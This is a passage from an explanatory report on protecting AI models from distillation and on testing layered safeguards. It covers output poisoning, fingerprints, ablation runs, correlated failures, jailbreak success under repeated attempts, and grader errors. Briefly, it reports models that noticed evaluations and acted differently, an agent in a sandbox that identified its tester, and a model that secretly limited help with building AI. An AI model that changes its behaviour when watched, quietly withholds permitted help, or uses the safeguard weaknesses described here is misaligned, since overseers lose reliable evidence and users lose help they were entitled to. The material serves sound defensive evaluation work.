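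The method worked even though the student in that experiment was a Llama model and the proxy was a Qwen model. A real provider would also have to guess which model the student would be. The teacher could get 70% of problems right while producing solutions that made the student worse when it trained on them. When Savani and colleagues tried to do the same damage by raising the sampling temperature, the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

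Accuracy doesn't capture everything a user would lose. A pupil using the model as a tutor, for example, needs explanations they can follow as well as correct answers. In a sample produced at about 71% accuracy, the teacher was asked about a painter's sales. It began with stray words, including "fiber" several times, and said its main role was to provide a kind of software request, before solving the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which the teacher switched to another language partway through answering a question in English.

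The protection may not last either. Javaheri and colleagues tested the method at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At first, students trained on altered solutions did worse than one trained on normal solutions. After reinforcement learning, the gap nearly vanished at the two weaker strengths, and those students did better than a model trained without distillation. The strongest version did lasting damage, but mostly because the teacher had become very bad. The models were tiny, with 1.5 billion parameters in the teacher and 0.5 billion in the student, but a provider would be unlikely to accept even the 10% loss.

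### Subtler changes and hidden marks

Later methods try to do less damage to the text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes one in which the provider instructs the model to write reasoning that is harder to learn from, and another that changes tokens after the model has written them. Its own method alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning and tries to keep the rest coherent. It also accounts for the risk of detection, since a distiller who spots altered answers can discard them. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies already check answers for such countermeasures.

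The agencies nevertheless recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. A provider will sometimes suspect the wrong person, who may then rely on the worsened answer. A refusal would have let that person know to look elsewhere. Anthropic's users objected when Fable 5 secretly limited help with building AI models, and the same objection applies here.

A provider can instead leave a statistical mark in its answers and look for it later in other companies' models. In a simple version, the software secretly divides the vocabulary in half at each position and slightly favours one half. A student model trained on enough of these answers learns some of the same preference.

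Suppose an unrelated model would choose from the favoured half 50% of the time, and a suspect model does so for 51.5% of 10,000 tokens. Chance would produce an excess that large about once in 740 tests. If the rate stays the same over 40,000 tokens, the probability falls to about one in a billion. The provider needs the longer test if it plans to check many models, because the shorter one would wrongly flag one or two of every 1,000 unrelated models.

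Student models pick up simple marks in a provider's answers only by accident, so the provider has to make the marks strong, which lowers the quality of the answers. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a proxy model to choose the tokens that make the mark easiest to detect in a student. On mathematics, conversation and coding, this gave stronger detection than earlier methods with little loss of quality, even without knowledge of the student's design.

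A fingerprint doesn't prevent copying, and it works only if the provider can get enough text from the suspect model. It also can't show who collected the answers. SenseTime bought some of its Claude transcripts from data vendors, and another developer might unknowingly pick up fingerprinted text from the public web. The fingerprint would also have to survive reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues warn that methods based on subtle patterns in text are often brittle.

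### What Fable 5's fallback protects

Fable 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 for suspected distillation, and Anthropic tells the user when this happens. An honest user flagged by mistake therefore gets a weaker model's normal answer rather than a deliberately damaged one. An exam board that wants thousands of worked solutions, for example, might trigger the fallback often.

It's hard to say how many honest users are wrongly flagged for distillation. The launch figure, a fallback in less than 5% of sessions, also covers the cyber, biology and chemistry classifiers. The rate for distillation alone must be lower, but the figure doesn't show how much lower, or how many of those flags were wrong.

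A distiller can still learn from the fallback's answers. Zhipu used Opus 4.8 as a teacher in June, so falling back to Opus protects only the abilities that Fable has and Opus lacks.

Fable's cyber classifiers seem to have done more to prevent distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's cyber skills before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, but gave up after the safeguards got in the way. Its staff then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

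### Whether the copies lack safeguards

The maker of a distilled copy can add its own interface safeguards, as DeepSeek does in its app. Most public statements about whether the copy's weights also contain adequate refusals are suspicions rather than measurements.

In February, Anthropic said that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to retain Claude's safeguards. By September, it was saying that those safeguards do not transfer. It published no test figures with either statement. In an April White House memo, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillers can deliberately strip out security protocols, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A distilled model's low refusal rate can't show whether someone removed the refusals on purpose or they never transferred.

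In NIST's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models complied with far more jailbroken requests than American models did. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not that distillation was the cause. DeepSeek may have put little effort into training its models to refuse requests on these subjects. Its political restrictions show that it can train a model to avoid a subject when it wants to. The result also isn't evidence about Alibaba, Moonshot or the other companies named.

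Experiments on student models give some reason to expect their refusals to be weak. Training on harmless data can weaken refusals a student model already has, and a distiller who wants coding skills has little reason to collect refusals from the teacher. But the outcome depends on the data. Training only on a teacher's simple refusals made two of Zhang's three student models safer.

A fair test would train one copy of a model on Claude's answers to coding questions and another copy on an equal number of human-written answers. If both became equally willing to fulfil harmful requests, ordinary fine-tuning would be enough to explain the loss of refusals. The tester should also try the finished products, since their makers may have added refusal training and classifiers.

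More worryingly, Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. If that holds up, blocking dangerous questions won't be enough to keep a distiller from building a dangerous model, because ordinary coding and reasoning answers would also contribute. Anthropic's report doesn't give the size of this effect, so it's hard to judge how much a provider should give up to prevent it.

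## Testing the safeguards together

By now the tutoring company has trained refusals into the tutor, written a system prompt, added classifiers and set limits on accounts and tools. It may have good test results for each safeguard. But an attacker on the website faces all of them at once, and the company can't work out their combined failure rate from the individual rates.

### Four runs, in order

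The company should use the same harmful and harmless requests in every run, so that it can compare the results.

| Run | What it shows | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare weights, with no system prompt or classifiers | What a school copy does with nothing around it | Anyone who holds the weights |
| 2. Each safeguard alone | Where each one is weak, and how many harmless requests it stops | The deployer; a business customer, for the classifiers it sets up |
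| 3. Full system as served | What users and attackers get | Anyone with an account, until the company suspends it |
| 4. Full system with one safeguard off | What that safeguard adds to the others | The deployer, or a tester for whom the deployer turns it off |

For the second run, the company has to give the output classifier harmful answers from another source, such as a model without safety training, because the classifier has nothing to catch if the tutor refuses every harmful request.

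In the third run, testers should use the ordinary website, with the account checks and request limits on. The company should also repeat the run with higher limits, because a real attacker may have months and a tester has perhaps two weeks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, and may vet those testers more carefully in return. It also warns that a company's own safety team may have blind spots even though it knows the system well, which is a reason to bring in outsiders too.

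### Switching off one safeguard at a time

*SAFESHIELD* (2026) has a good example of the fourth run. It uses 400 harmful requests to test a set of safeguards around a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which is close to the tutor's size.

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.25% | 0.3 seconds |
| Without the input check | 6.75% | 4.0 seconds |
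| Without the output check | 0.25% | 0.3 seconds |
| Without either check | 16.5% | 2.4 seconds |
| Bare model | 15.75% | 2.5 seconds |

Turning off the output check alone made no difference because the input check had already stopped nearly every attack. With the input check off, the output check cut attack success from 16.5% to 6.75%. A company that switches off only one safeguard at a time might therefore delete a useful one to save money, so it should also test with pairs switched off.

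The full system's 0.25% rate comes from one success in 400 requests, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%. Also, nobody in this test rewrote a failed request and tried again.

Testing the whole system can also expose faults in the software that connects the parts. In another *SAFESHIELD* experiment, the input checks ran and recorded their decisions, but the software didn't act on them. The system stopped 54.0% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%.

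It helps to record each safeguard's decision on each request. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a defence that first used a classifier to choose which requests needed protection. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and protected every request.

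### Why the failure rates don't multiply

Suppose one safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests and another misses 5%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. But if half the requests that get past the first also get past the second, together they miss 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, which is no better than the second safeguard alone.

Failures tend to coincide because some requests are hard for everything. Say that 90% of harmful requests are obvious, and each of two classifiers misses 2% of them. The other 10% are obscure, and each classifier misses 80% of those. Each one then misses 9.8% overall, and multiplying predicts that both will miss about 1%. In fact they both miss

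0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.80² = 6.4%,

even though their failures are independent within each group.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an agent's actions before they take effect, both alone and in pairs. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their misses were independent, the pair would have missed 1.1%, but it missed 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when paired with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

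Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge, it is about 2.1.

Choosing the second judge from a different company hardly helped. Improving one layer also did not necessarily improve the whole system. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

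This gives the tutoring company a reason to combine safeguards that work in different ways, such as a classifier and a review of account history. But the evidence is limited, because no attacker adapted to the safeguards in Yang's test. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a subject they weren't written for, and a layer that weak adds little even if it is independent of the others.

Even knowing exactly which requests defeat each safeguard isn't enough to predict how well the safeguards work together. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards around an older model, Vicuna-7B, first separately and then together. One of them, a guard classifier, provided nearly all the protection, so they also tested the other six without it. In the separate attacks, 47% of harmful requests got past every one of the six. When they attacked the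 six together, 57% got through. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so combining them helped less than half as much as expected from the separate attacks.

The assembled system also refused more harmless requests than predicted. In the separate tests, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some of these safeguards change the text the model receives, so the others were no longer operating under the conditions in which they had been tested.

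### What repeated attempts do

A low failure rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 400 attempts is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ = 86.5%.

Detection greatly lowers the attacker's chance of success. Suppose each attempt also has a 2% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker then succeeds before losing the account only 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20%, of the time. With five accounts, the chance rises back to 67%.

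Repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent. Bayoumi and colleagues gave an automated attacker ten tries at each of 300 harmful requests. Against an unprotected Qwen model, a single prompt from a standard test set worked 34% of the time. Ten independent tries at that rate would succeed on 98% of requests, but the attacker succeeded on 74%, presumably because the model resists some requests however they are worded.

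The rise was still large enough to change the conclusion about their defence, which adds safety instructions to each request and has the model review its own answer. Attack success rose from 9.7% on the fixed prompts to 45.0% when the attacker had ten tries. The attacker didn't need to learn much from the model's replies, since one that never saw them still succeeded on 41 of a sample of 100 requests. The defence also raised refusals of harmless requests from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen, and from 8.0% to 25.6% on a Llama model.

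### The cost of a bypass

A success rate depends on how hard the testers tried, so they should also report what a bypass cost them.

| Measure | What it helps the company judge | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | How much skill and patience an attacker needs | Luck, and methods that someone has already published |
| Number of attempts | How many chances the company has to notice | Automation, which makes attempts cheap |
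| Money | Which attackers could afford it | Falling prices, and unpaid time spent building tools |
| Lost answer quality | Whether the answer is still worth having | The particular jailbreak, and the grader |

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The comparison covers only two systems, and AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

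The jailbreaks AISI found reliably produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. By contrast, the attacks in Anthropic's classifier research made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions. A tester therefore has to measure how much each jailbreak reduces the accuracy of the model's answers.

Progress up to late 2025 was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and breaking the same model could take far less time on other subjects than on biology. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks robustness depends most on the developer's effort.

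Open-weight models were much quicker to break than the best-defended served models, but they took about as long as served models from less careful providers. Putting a model behind an interface therefore gives little protection unless the deployer also builds strong safeguards there. The time needed to find a jailbreak matters less for the school copies, because an attacker can retrain the weights.

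Measurements of how many hours experts need to break a system's safeguards can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool might need far fewer hours than AISI's experts did in 2025.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers judge the remaining risk by combining the effort a bypass takes with experts' estimates of who might attack. Suppose 100 people a year want weapons help from the tutor, of whom 40 would persist for more than ten minutes and 5 for more than seven hours. Raising the time a bypass takes from ten minutes to seven hours then cuts the number who succeed from about 40 to about 5. This result depends on how accurate the guess about persistence is, and it may no longer hold if one person publishes a working method.

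### How a test can mislead

Some tests are too easy to show whether a safeguard helps. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped two popular sets of harmful prompts because their unprotected models already refused all but 0.7% of the prompts in one set and 2.2% in the other, so no defence could have shown much improvement.

A safeguard can also work well against one kind of attack and badly against another. One filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study blocked every prompt from one automated attack and none from a second. The study's guard classifier let through 3% of prompts from the main attack, but 19% from another that used one-thirtieth of the search effort. The company should hire testers who use several methods and can switch when one fails.

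**The automated grader makes mistakes too.** When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent it the same text twice, it changed its verdict on whether the answer was harmful 4.7% of the time. It refused to give a verdict on 240 of about 8,000 answers, and a second grader found 167 of those harmful. Counting the refusals as safe answers would have lowered measured attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers by hand, most of them difficult cases, and found 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated grader.

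Grading errors matter most when real failures are rare. If the tutor fulfils 10 of 2,000 harmful requests, a judge that misses 30% of harmful answers finds 7 of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers, it adds about 20 false failures. The reported rate is then 1.35% instead of 0.5%, and most of the reported failures aren't real. Someone should read every flagged answer and a sample of the rest.

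The company also has to decide how to score a request that a safeguard sends to a person for review. One judge in Yang's study missed 1.4% of dangerous actions when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they didn't. The choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. A referral should count as a catch only if someone will review it before the action goes ahead.

**Some models recognise a test.** AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model that reasoned about doing badly on purpose, though in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name, despite precautions. A 3-billion-parameter tutor is probably less likely to recognise a test. The company can still reduce the risk cheaply by wording test questions the way pupils do and sending them through ordinary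 accounts.

Test material can also give away the answer. The actions in Yang's study came with human-written descriptions that often named the threat. One judge stopped all 87 dangerous actions in one collection when the descriptions were visible, but failed to stop 7 of them when the descriptions were hidden.

**Results from an earlier student may not apply to the new one.** The company can reuse its old test questions, but it has to run them again on the new student. Deniz and colleagues found that a distilled model scored far worse on text altered to mislead it than an ordinary model with the same design. A better overall score can also hide a loss in one area. In their tests, GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than its predecessor overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy.

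### When to test again

Not every change requires the whole plan.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New distillation or fine-tuning | All four runs, after retraining any probe |
| New system prompt | The full system, and the runs with one safeguard off |
| New tool | The same, plus tests of the tool's permissions and of harmful text in its results |
| New classifier or threshold | That classifier alone, the full system, and the runs with one safeguard off |
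| Newly published jailbreak | The full system, and the bare weights for the school copies |

Some changes happen without the company knowing. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus as a judge, but a different version answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each reply. A company that rents a model or a classifier should log the model name on every call and retest when it changes.

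A small nightly test can catch the rest. Suppose the tutor normally fails on 1% of harmful requests, and the company sends it 200 each night, drawn at random from a larger set. The company would expect about 2 failures a night. An alarm set to go off at 7 or more failures would do so by chance once or twice a year. If the failure rate rose to 5%, the alarm would have a nearly 90% chance of going off on the first night.

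### What a reviewer should ask to see

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and then justify the claim that all this is enough. It also recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess it. A school authority reviewing the tutor could ask for:

- the requirement itself, including which attackers the company has in mind and how much time and money it assumes they have
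- the exact versions of the weights, system prompt, classifiers and thresholds in each test
- the number of requests and failures in each of the four runs, with wrong refusals of harmless questions alongside
- who did the testing, for how long, with what access, and whether they could try again after a failure
- how the company graded the answers, how often people agreed with the automated judge, and how it scored referrals and missing verdicts
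- separate results for the school copies, including after someone has retrained them
- the date of the last full test, and every change since then
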